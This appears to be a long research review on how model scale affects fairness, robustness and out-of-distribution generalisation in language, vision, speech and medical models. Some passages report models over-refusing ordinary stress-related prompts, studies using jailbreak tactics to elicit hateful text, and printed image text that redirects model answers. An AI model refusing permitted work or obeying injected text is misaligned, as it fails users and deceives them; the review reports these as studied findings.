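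Equal accuracy on factual questions doesn't guarantee equally good advice. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found that replies were about equally polite across accents (88% of comparisons were ties) but not always equally helpful. The largest helpfulness gap within LFM2-Audio was 0.59 points, between Southern British and Eastern European accents. The gap for Qwen3-Omni, which gave the best replies overall, was 0.14 points. But when an automated judge picked the best and worst replies from small sets, no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English.

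Accent seems to matter less when models assess job candidates than when they give advice. In a test with 24 speakers, *VIBE* (2026) reports an average bias score of 1.97 for reviewing candidates and 8.25 for advice. The models that were most biased on these recordings also tended to be the most biased on a second set with different accents. These results compare different systems, so they don't show whether a larger version of the same system would be fairer.

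### More images and the label "criminal"

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, varied the amount of training data as well as model size. They compared CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, which has 400 million images with captions, with models trained on LAION-2B, which has 2 billion. The models matched each of 597 portraits, all of people with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts, to one of eight captions. The captions described the subject as a human being, an animal, one of three kinds of ape, a thief, a criminal or a suspicious person.

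The table shows how often the models chose "criminal" after training on the smaller dataset and then on the larger one:

| Group | ViT-B-16, 150 million parameters | ViT-B-32, 151 million | ViT-L-14, 428 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino men | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
| White men | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian men | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% | 0% → 29% |
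| Black women | 44% → 33% | 81% → 8% | 21% → 41% |
| White women | 13% → 21% | 9% → 1% | 2% → 23% |

With more training data, the two smaller models labeled far fewer men as criminals, while the largest model labeled far more. The effect of adding parameters also depended on the data. With 400 million images, the largest model labeled far fewer Black men as criminals than the smaller models did. With 2 billion, it labeled more of them as criminals than ViT-B-16 did and about as many as ViT-B-32.

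In ViT-B-32, the rate of harmful labels fell for both Black and White men, but the gap between their rates grew from 10 percentage points to 46. In ViT-L-14, both rates rose and the gap grew from 4 points to 16, although the ratio between the rates fell from about 1.5 to 1.3.

Besides adding data, LAION's curators accepted looser matches between images and captions for the larger dataset. Judging by the model file names, the models trained on it also processed more images in total. Birhane and colleagues warn that different captions or training settings could reverse the results. The study shows that scaling up web data can make a model's labels much more harmful, but it has too few training runs to show that this usually happens in larger models.

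### Fairness at three model sizes

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, tested language models on 12 datasets that represent practical uses, and grouped them by how much harm a biased answer could do. Most of the tests change details such as a person's sex or ethnicity and measure how much the results change. The researchers converted each result to a score where higher means fairer. They compared three Llama models:

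| Possible harm | Examples | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Medicine, law, recruitment, mental health | 45.7 | 46.8 | 45.5 |
| Moderate | Education, recommendations, translation | 37.7 | 46.3 | 26.7 |
| Mild | News summaries, chatbots | 41.0 | 52.7 | 55.0 |

Fairness improved steadily with model size only for mild uses. The average for severe uses barely changed because large gains and losses offset each other. Between the smallest and largest models, fairness rose from 13 to 47 in recruitment and fell from 64 to 12 in a test about everyday stress.

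The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because the largest model belongs to the Llama 3.1 generation and the other two to Llama 3.2, so the models differ in training as well as size. Mekky and colleagues also counted refusals as unfairness. The 3-billion-parameter model refused more than 6,200 prompts in the stress test, often when the prompts contained words such as "teenager". Refusing to help some groups is unequal treatment, but a developer would fix refusals differently from prejudiced answers.

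As in speech recognition, a model can score well on fairness by doing badly for everyone. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the Llama models scored only 12–25% but varied by less than 2 points between groups. Commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 46–60% and varied by 5 to 7 points.

### Refusals that protect some groups more than others

A model can also treat groups unequally by refusing to write hateful text about some of them but not others. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on almost 44,000 requests for such text about 16 groups, in English and Portuguese. The requests used tactics meant to get around the models' safety training. Automated judges voted on whether each reply was harmful, and the majority vote agreed with human reviewers about 90% of the time.

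The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model gave safe replies to 2% of the requests, and the 32-billion-parameter model gave them to 16%. The standard deviation of this rate across groups rose from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. The larger model's rate was 31% for requests about Black people, but only 7% for those about people with mental disabilities and 8% for those about people with physical disabilities. The rates for the two disability groups probably still rose slightly, since the smaller model gave hardly any safe replies for any group, but most of the improvement went to other groups.

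Not every model followed this pattern. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models in the study, gave safe replies to 36% of requests, more than Qwen-3-32B, Gemma-3-27B (24%) or GPT-4o mini (28%). Its standard deviation was 5.9 points, slightly lower than Qwen-3-32B's, even though its average was more than twice as high. Brito and colleagues take this as evidence that safety training, not the number of parameters, limits how evenly a model protects people.

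The groups ranked in a similar order in Portuguese, but the differences between them were smaller. In English, the average rate for Black people was 12.3 points above the overall average, compared with 4.9 points in Portuguese. Rates for disabled people were 8.1 points below average in English and 4.1 points below in Portuguese. The researchers suspect that safety training reflects which groups get the most attention in American debates.

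### Pretraining data, size or post-training?

Pretraining data is a plausible source of dialect prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues point out that web text contains stereotypes about speakers of African American English, including parodies of the dialect. Developers filter out much of the openly racist text but don't screen for prejudice against a dialect. According to research that Haq and Saldías summarise, African American English makes up only 0.007–0.18% of documents in major training datasets, and quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate share of it. None of the dialect experiments described here retrained a model on different text, so it remains uncertain how much pretraining data contributes to the prejudice.

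Increasing model size can strengthen associations already in the data, as it may have done in T5 and RoBERTa. But the differences between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and between Llama-3.2-1B and much larger models, suggest that post-training affects what users see at least as much as size does. Post-training can also add bias. Haq and Saldías cite evidence that reward models, which score answers during post-training, are about 4% less accurate on African American English and tend to prefer White mainstream English.

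Letting a model reason before it answers may also help. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) adapted a psychological test of how readily people associate groups with particular words. Reasoning reduced implicit bias by up to 91%, but the effect varied between models and types of bias. In Mekky and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model o4-mini scored higher for fairness than the average of three other commercial models in severe uses (64.3 against 53.9), but lower in moderate ones (48.3 against 61.0).

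A model's reasoning can differ depending on whether the material fits a stereotype. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models generally used more tokens for pairings that went against common associations, much as people take longer over them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite on race and gender, apparently because stereotyped pairings activated its safety training. Token counts don't measure how fairly a model treats people, and these comparisons between models don't isolate the effect of scale.

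Fine-tuning models to treat dialects more evenly has had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give the dialect and standard English versions of a tweet the same rating, the one it had originally given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, this reduced the average gap between the two ratings for about half of the 12 traits, though the paper is inconsistent about which ones. When the model saw both versions together, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Simply instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results varied more from run to run.

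Fine-tuning had a larger effect on refusals. Brito and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B to prefer a refusal over its own harmful answer to the same hateful request. They left out every example about Native Americans, yet the rate of safe replies to requests about that group rose from 32% to 73%. Training on some groups can therefore help protect another without a larger model. But the researchers did not test harmless requests, so the model may have learned to refuse more often in general. That could make it less useful to people who mention their identity in an ordinary question, a problem that Haq and Saldías had found in other models.

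## Do larger language models cope better with unfamiliar inputs and tasks?

Larger language models usually give more correct answers on unfamiliar inputs, but they don't reliably lose less accuracy than smaller models when the input changes. In recent tests, size helped with some changes, made no difference with others, and made models easier to mislead with text printed on an image. In 2026, AI systems also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so they can clearly go beyond the solutions in their training data, but it is much less clear how much of that ability came from scale.

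### What counts as unfamiliar?

Photographs from an eleventh camera trap are new to a classifier trained on photographs from ten others, but it is much harder to tell what is new to a language model. Large models learn from trillions of tokens, so a question that looks new may have appeared in their training data. Most developers of leading models keep that data secret. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, say this makes it very difficult to measure how far a test question lies from what a model has learned.

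Researchers therefore use substitutes:

- **Altered wording or format.** The task stays the same, but its surface changes in a way that training text rarely does.
- **New combinations.** The model knows each step but has probably not seen the steps together.
- **Unsolved problems.** The training data can't contain a solution because nobody had one.

None of these guarantees that an input is unfamiliar in every respect. An unsolved problem, for example, may be solvable with methods that appear in thousands of textbooks. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by training small models from scratch on artificial data. They know exactly what data the models have learned from, but the tasks are far simpler than handling ordinary language.

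### Early results with small models

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) examined whether a larger model is better on every example or only on average. They used five sizes of BERT, an early language model, on tasks including the sentence-comparison test MultiNLI.

Comparing one copy of each model would have been misleading. One copy of BERT-Large did worse than one copy of the smaller BERT-Base on 4.5% of the examples and better on 7%. But two copies of BERT-Base that differed only in fine-tuning seed disagreed on about 8% of the examples, so the 4.5% could have been noise.

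Zhong and colleagues therefore trained 50 copies of each size and recorded how often each example was answered correctly. To estimate the effect of chance, they also formed two groups that each contained half of the small models and half of the large ones. Any difference between those groups must be luck. This gives a lower limit:

share of examples where the larger model is really worse ≥ share with an observed drop of at least t − share with such a drop between the mixed groups.

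On 4.2% of the MultiNLI examples, BERT-Large's accuracy was at least 40 percentage points lower than that of the tiny BERT-Mini. Chance explained a gap this large on about 0.3% of examples, so at least about 4% were harder for the larger model, even though its average accuracy was 10 points higher. Across three tasks, this lower limit ranged from 1% to 4%. Some of these examples had wrong or disputable labels, but others were labeled correctly. The MultiNLI examples were all in-distribution, so larger models can do worse on some cases even without a distribution shift.

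Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, looked at shifts between datasets, such as from one collection of film reviews to another. They compared models at equal ID accuracy and measured effective robustness, averaged over several OOD test sets:

| Change to the model | Judging pairs of sentences | Judging whether reviews are positive | Finding answers in a passage |
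|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters (BERT) | Little change | Higher | Little change |
| More pretraining text (RoBERTa, 10 million to 1 billion tokens) | Higher | Higher | No significant change |
| Fine-tuning with prompts in ordinary language | Higher, with few training examples | Higher, with few training examples | Not tested |

On every task, more parameters and more pretraining text each reduced the number of labelled examples a model needed to reach a given ID accuracy, but often without making it more robust. Robustness did improve on reviews, except when models learned from single sentences and then had to judge whole paragraphs. In that case, larger models improved on the sentences but not on the paragraphs, so their effective robustness fell. Zero-shot models were no more robust than ones fine-tuned with prompts, whereas zero-shot use had helped with CLIP.

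Inverse scaling means that performance gets worse as models grow. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a case found by Qiu and colleagues in 2022, in which models had to translate new combinations of phrases into a formal language. Fine-tuned models stayed level or got worse with size. Models that learned from examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters, improved with size, but smaller fine-tuned models still performed better. Larger models were better at the grammar of the formal language but more prone to certain kinds of overfitting.

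### Unusual tokens

A tokeniser always splits a given text into tokens in the same way, although its vocabulary allows many other splits. For instance, it might treat "time" as one token, even though the tokens "ti" and "me" spell the same word. Models train almost entirely on the standard splits, so the others are among the few inputs that researchers can confidently call unfamiliar, even when the training data are secret.

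In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) gave models the same text split into tokens in randomly chosen ways, in up to 27 languages. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on questions about a passage (MLQA) and school mathematics (MGSM). The losses in points below are approximate and calculated from the average scores.

| Test | Result | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
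|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLQA | Score with standard tokens | 47.6 | 58.1 | 65.3 |
| MLQA | Relative loss with random tokens | 14.65% | 12.00% | 10.84% |
| MLQA | Loss in points | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| MGSM | Score with standard tokens | 44.3 | 45.9 | 45.3 |
| MGSM | Relative loss with random tokens | 21.1% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MGSM | Loss in points | 9.3 | 9.2 | 7.3 |

Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that larger models are modestly more robust. The evidence is better in mathematics, where larger models lost less in both absolute and relative terms. On MLQA, every size lost about 7 points, and the relative loss fell only because the larger models started from a higher score. The largest model is still clearly the best choice for inputs with unusual tokens, since it still scored about 58 on them.

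Differences between model families were larger. Averaged over six tests, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its score and Qwen3-8B lost 11.4%, although they are about the same size. Sensitivity also varied between languages, and tended to be greater for languages whose words the tokeniser already breaks into many pieces.

Fine-tuning on varied tokenizations raised accuracy but barely changed the relative loss from switching to random tokenization. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English science questions, each split into tokens in 30 different ways. Average accuracy across languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with standard tokenization and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random tokenization. The relative loss was 8.5% before fine-tuning and 8.6% after.

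### Misleading text on an image

In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), Wani, Suglia and colleagues altered the images in multiple-choice questions. They shifted, cropped, rescaled or rotated them, or printed a message such as "Answer is X" on top. The printed message never named the answer that the model had originally given. The table shows how often this text changed the answer, and the share of images for which at least one alteration of any kind did so:

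| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on original images | Answers changed by text | Images affected by any alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 61.7% | 19.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 4 billion | 65.4% | 27.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 65.7% | 19.6% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 47.0% | 20.3% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 53.0% | 31.6% | 67.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5 billion | 33.0% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
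| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 billion | 55.9% | 8.7% | 25.5% |

Accuracy rose with size in every family, but stability did not. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was about as stable as the smallest, and the 4-billion-parameter model was less stable than both. On a second, harder benchmark, every larger Qwen3-VL model was less stable than the smallest. A 32-billion-parameter version changed its answers the most, but Wani and colleagues don't rely on that result because the model's accuracy on unaltered images was oddly low.

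The figures measure how easily the model's answers change, not how much accuracy it loses, because some changes correct mistakes. With the smallest Qwen model, the printed text corrected 881 wrong answers and spoiled 685 right ones, partly because a message that names something other than the model's wrong answer will sometimes name the right one.

Wani and colleagues suggest that larger models draw sharper but more fragile boundaries between answers. For the printed text, a simpler explanation may be that larger models are better at reading a message and acting on it. In the smallest Qwen model, random letters changed only 6.4% of answers and empty boxes 4.3%, so most of the effect came from the message's meaning. An unusual tokenisation contains no message to act on, which could be why size helped there.

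### Sentence patterns that stand in for a subject

A model can also learn to associate a type of sentence with a type of answer. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is, and gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The nonsense question has the same sequence of parts of speech as the real one.

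To test the effect of size, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on artificial sentences about facts from Wikipedia. Each subject area had its own sentence pattern. They then asked for the same facts using a pattern from another area:

| Parameters | Usual pattern | Pattern from another area | Drop | Paraphrase, same area | Paraphrase, another area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
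| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Larger models coped much better with a paraphrase from the same subject area. Greater size did not consistently help when the pattern came from another area, and the 13-billion-parameter model had the largest drop. When an antonym reversed the meaning of the sentence, all three sizes still gave the usual answer about 90% of the time.

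Shaib and colleagues built a perfect link between pattern and subject into the training data, a textual counterpart to the link between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds. A thirteenfold increase in parameters failed to overcome it, though the experiment doesn't measure how common such links are in real text. They also found signs of the same problem without any artificial training. On a test of whether posts are positive or negative, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with synonyms in a familiar pattern and 0.48 with the pattern of another task.

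### Step-by-step reasoning on new combinations

Models often answer better when they write out intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao and colleagues tested whether those steps still work outside the training distribution. They trained models from scratch on two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each task applied two operations in a row.

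The models made no errors on pairs of operations they had trained on. When they had learned three of the four possible pairs, they gave the right answer for the fourth only 0.01% of the time, even though they wrote the correct steps every time. Models that had learned the two operations in one order and were tested on the other wrote the wrong steps but always reached the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five.

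Size made little difference. Models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters behaved alike, and pretrained models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters followed similar trends after fine-tuning on the puzzles. Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution. They support this with a limit on the error:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

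B is the largest possible error on one example, Δ is the total variation distance between training and test data, and n is the number of training examples. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ. It only caps the error, so it doesn't prove that models must fail on new combinations. If every test case is of a kind absent from training, Δ is 1 and the limit is above 2B, although the error can't exceed B.

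The real evidence therefore comes from the experiments, in which the models had very little to generalise from. A model that has seen three pairs of operations can memorise them as easily as learn a general rule. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found a similar failure with images, where accuracy dropped by 27–95% on unseen combinations of concepts. Fixing this took a wider range of concepts and combinations, not just more images of the same ones. Zhao and colleagues' models also recovered quickly when about one fine-tuning example in 6,700 showed the missing operation.

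Reinforcement learning may teach more general methods than copying worked solutions does, since it rewards a model for reaching the right answer. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve puzzles with more numbers than those it had trained on, and could handle expressions with structures it had never seen, although some structures remained difficult. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a model trained on problems of at most four steps solved ones with up to 11.

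The training data still set limits. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) pretrained models on two operations separately and then tested them on both in sequence. The models got 0% right, and reinforcement learning didn't help until a modest share of the pretraining data contained the combination.

*Composition-RL* (2026) allows a direct comparison between model size and training data. Its test joins three mathematics problems, so that each answer feeds into the next problem. Some of the models had practised on pairs of joined problems, and none on triples:

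| Parameters | Accuracy without pairs in training | Accuracy with pairs in training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Training on pairs improved the smallest model as much as increasing its size to 14 billion parameters did. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 30 points to 11. Scores in both columns rose with model size, though not steadily.

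A model that can combine known steps may still fail to find a new strategy. In *OMEGA* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model learned individual mathematical skills through reinforcement learning and often scored above 69% on them, but its accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a different approach.

Pang and Wang (*Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, 2026) found that a model can abandon a good strategy it already has. They trained another 7-billion-parameter model to work backwards through short programs, finding inputs that would produce a given output. It solved about 90% of new programs of the familiar kind, usually by deriving the input step by step. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the model had to find more solutions, but fell to 6% when the programs' inputs and outputs differed in length. On those programs, the model mostly guessed whole strings one after another until it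 ran out of space.

Pang and Wang then mixed in programs with only one possible input for each output. These tasks were no harder and were less like the test, but derivation was more certain to give the correct answer. The model used derivation almost twice as often on the difficult cases and became much more accurate on them, while its accuracy on familiar programs hardly changed. So two models of the same size and ID accuracy could differ greatly in out-of-distribution accuracy.

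### Proofs of open problems

The strongest evidence against the "mirage" view comes from research mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A month later, the company released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, according to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, as did proofs of VP ≠ VNP from Anthropic and OpenAI.

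VP ≠ VNP concerns a calculation on square grids of numbers. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a grid with n rows, the permanent is

the sum, over every way σ of choosing one entry from each row and column, of a₁,σ(1) × a₂,σ(2) × … × aₙ,σ(n).

The determinant uses the same products but gives some of them a minus sign. Computers can find determinants quickly, even though the formula has an enormous number of terms. The question, open since the late 1970s, was whether a similar shortcut exists for the permanent using additions and multiplications.

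It doesn't. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c above zero.

A shortcut would need at most n^k operations for some fixed k, or 2^(k × log n) with logarithms to base 2. No such k exists, because (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of log n. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson singled out another AI result as the most exciting to him of several. It reached only n² log log n, barely more than the n² entries in the grid.

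No training set contained these proofs, so the models must have produced long chains of correct reasoning that no one had written down. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning fails whenever it leaves the training distribution. The toy models of Zhao and colleagues are a poor guide to what today's best systems can do.

It is harder to tell how far the proofs are from the training data, because a new theorem can follow from a new combination of familiar techniques. Human mathematicians also mostly combine known ideas, as Gasarch (2026) implies in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* by joking that AI merely does this, unlike most mathematicians.

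Some expert opinion supports the view that proving VP ≠ VNP took more than that. The Cambridge researcher Tom Gur considers the advance far beyond the techniques mathematicians previously had, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report. The two AI companies' proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

The record also includes only successes, whereas OOD accuracy counts failures too. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems it received in October, which is a very high rate for problems that experts had left open. Absolute performance on new problems has risen greatly, but the model's success rate on open problems can't be compared with its rate on equally hard problems that have known solutions, so it doesn't show whether the gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems has narrowed.

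Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Bill Gasarch, still expects a limit. He argues in his post there, *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that the P versus NP problem needs techniques AI won't devise on its own. The problem, an older relative of VP ≠ VNP, asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In December, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he repeated in another post on the blog, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that nobody should expect AI to settle P versus NP soon.

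He may be right, but such forecasts have often been wrong, as he readily admits. In 2022 he said machine learning apparently could not learn to add up a long list of numbers, and he hoped that AI might one day fill in the details of his proofs. He did not imagine that it would be finding proofs itself within five years.

### How much was due to scale?

The Navier–Stokes effort combined a stronger model with a lot of search. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", ran roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars. The Next Web reports that the effort took about 88 hours. If all the agents worked throughout, the same amount of work would take one agent about a century.

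These figures don't show how much of the result came from the model and how much from the search. A more capable model may have more parameters, but it may also have had better data or more reinforcement learning. The smaller experiments make it plausible that pretraining supplies the techniques, reinforcement learning trains the model to combine them, and search tries many combinations. Testing this would require repeating the work with a smaller model, without the reinforcement learning, or with a single agent.

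People contributed too. OpenAI began the effort after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes, had been solved. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already made progress on closely related equations, using a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

Proof checking makes search far more useful. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote its whole result in Lean, while Buckmaster held back one result because its verification had not finished. Gasarch points out that a person still has to check that the Lean statement is the theorem they meant. The computer can then reject any faulty proof of it.

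If a model has a 0.1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. A proof checker can then pick out a correct proof from the thousands of failures. In a field without a checker, someone who asks the same model an equally difficult question once has a 99.9% chance of getting a wrong answer.

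## Does scale make medical models reliable across hospitals and patient groups?

Larger models and pretraining datasets usually make medical models more accurate on data from other hospitals, but they don't reliably remove differences in performance between patient groups. How much scale helps depends on the task, the model's design and the source of the data. For chest X-rays, part of the performance difference between racial groups comes from the cut-off score for reporting a disease. The difference persisted with every pretrained model in the largest comparison.

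Medical models face both out-of-distribution and subgroup failures. A new hospital has different equipment, patients and disease rates. Within a hospital, groups of patients differ in how often they are ill and in the care they have already received, and signs of that care can be visible in medical images.

### Detecting the treatment instead of the disease

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air getting between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on later X-rays.

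Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, had a radiologist review the mistakes of a network trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain, although 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. The network's AUROC (where guessing scores 0.5) was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without.

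The cases without drains matter most because a pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. A hospital that saw only the overall figure would not know that the network did worst on patients without drains, who most needed a diagnosis.

The same gap appeared on CheXpert, a collection from another hospital, where *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. Pretraining on images and text has not removed the gap. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six such models, and all six did worse on images without drains.

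Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at one of the six in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They trained a simple classifier on its features, which had an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This gap is much smaller than the one from 2019, but they seem to have compared patients with drains only with other patients with drains, so spotting a drain would have helped the model less. Their drain labels were also unreliable. For patients without pneumothorax, the labels came from another network, which had missed a drain in three of the five images they inspected.

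The make of scanner can also predict the diagnosis. In the training images that Pedersen and colleagues took from the Spanish collection PadChest, two makes each accounted for about half of the images, but 219 of the 248 images with a pneumothorax came from just one make. More images from that hospital would probably show the same pattern.

### A scaling law for electrocardiograms

In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) pretrained more than 120 models on recordings from CODE, a dataset of 2.3 million electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The models were ResNets and transformers with between 20,000 and 200 million parameters. Supervised models learned to recognise six heart conditions from labelled recordings, while self-supervised models learned from the recordings alone, for instance by filling in hidden heartbeats.

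The researchers tested the models on new CODE recordings and on eleven outside tasks. For each outside task, they trained only a new last layer, using that dataset's own labelled examples. The out-of-distribution results therefore show how useful a model's features are at a hospital that has labelled some of its own recordings. A model used without the new layer would probably do worse.

They fitted the same law to the loss on familiar and on outside data:

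L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β).

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pretraining recordings, and E is the loss floor. Increasing N or D tenfold halves its part of the loss if its exponent is 0.3, and reduces that part by about a fifth if the exponent is 0.1.

On familiar recordings, α was above 0.9 for the supervised models, so the term that depends on parameters soon became negligible. Adding parameters stopped improving these models at about a million, and the amount of data then limited them (β was 0.13 for transformers and 0.39 for ResNets). The self-supervised models kept improving with more parameters and more data.

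On outside datasets, the kind of scale that helped depended on the task and the training method:

- **Heart rhythms in the PTB-XL dataset.** The supervised transformer had an α of 0.703 and a β of 0.024. Ten times the parameters would remove 80% of the part that depends on parameters, but ten times the data would remove only 5% of the part that depends on data.
- **Structural heart disease**, which was not among the six conditions in the pretraining labels. For transformers, β was 0.004 with supervised pretraining and 0.366 with self-supervised pretraining.
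- **Predicting death.** The supervised transformer had an α of 0.028 and a β of 0.011, so neither kind of scale helped much.

On average, β was 16 times as high for self-supervised transformers as for supervised ones, and 4 times as high for ResNets. Extra parameters helped ResNets more than transformers. Matching the benefit of making a ResNet 10 times as large would require making a supervised transformer 19 times as large, or a self-supervised one 288 times as large.

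When α is high, a modest increase in parameters is enough, so developers need not spend most of their compute on parameters. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the best use of a hundred times the compute is about 40 times the data and 2.5 times the parameters.

Li and colleagues point out that all the exponents for outside data were positive, so both kinds of scale helped. But their formula doesn't allow negative exponents, so it can't show that a larger model did worse. The measured losses show a few such cases. Each cell gives the lowest loss among models with fewer than 100,000 parameters, then among those with about 100 million or more:

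| Outside task | Supervised transformer | Self-supervised transformer | Supervised ResNet | Self-supervised ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythms (CPSC2018) | 0.303 → 0.234 | 0.292 → 0.207 | 0.182 → 0.131 | 0.285 → 0.172 |
| Structural heart disease | 0.236 → 0.221 | 0.230 → 0.215 | 0.241 → 0.228 | 0.232 → 0.213 |
| Admission to intensive care | 0.212 → 0.206 | 0.207 → 0.200 | 0.203 → 0.201 | 0.208 → 0.200 |
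| Shape of the signal (PTB-XL) | 0.194 → 0.205 | 0.177 → 0.172 | 0.192 → 0.193 | 0.199 → 0.177 |

The loss floor also depended on the model's design and training method. On the CPSC2018 heart rhythms, the fitted curves level off at a loss of 0.209 for supervised transformers and 0.184 for self-supervised ones. A supervised ResNet with fewer than 100,000 parameters reached 0.182, which is lower than the fitted curves predict for either type of transformer with any amount of compute.

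Progress on familiar recordings carried over only weakly. Li and colleagues related the two losses with the kind of power law that Brandfonbrener and colleagues had fitted to language models:

OOD loss above floor ≈ K × (ID loss above floor)^κ.

The average κ was 0.13 for both supervised designs, so halving the excess loss on familiar data removed only about 9% of the excess loss elsewhere. For self-supervised models, the average was higher, at 0.27 for ResNets and 0.47 for transformers, although their loss on familiar data comes from a different task. The individual values are rough. Eight of the 44 are exactly 0.050, which suggests the fitting procedure hit a lower limit.

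Public ECG models also don't consistently improve with more parameters or pretraining data. After fine-tuning, ECG-FM, with 91 million parameters and 1.5 million pretraining recordings, had an average AUROC of 0.882. HuBERT-ECG, which is about the same size but was pretrained on six times as many recordings, scored 0.839, the same as a ResNet with 6 million parameters pretrained on 0.4 million recordings. Pretraining still helped, since the best model without it scored 0.812.

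### More data or closer data?

Studies of medical images also find gains from scale, but only under certain conditions. *Towards Generalist Intelligence in Dentistry* (2025) reports that larger models did consistently better than smaller ones when pretrained on a large collection of dental images, but could do worse when pretrained on only 10,000.

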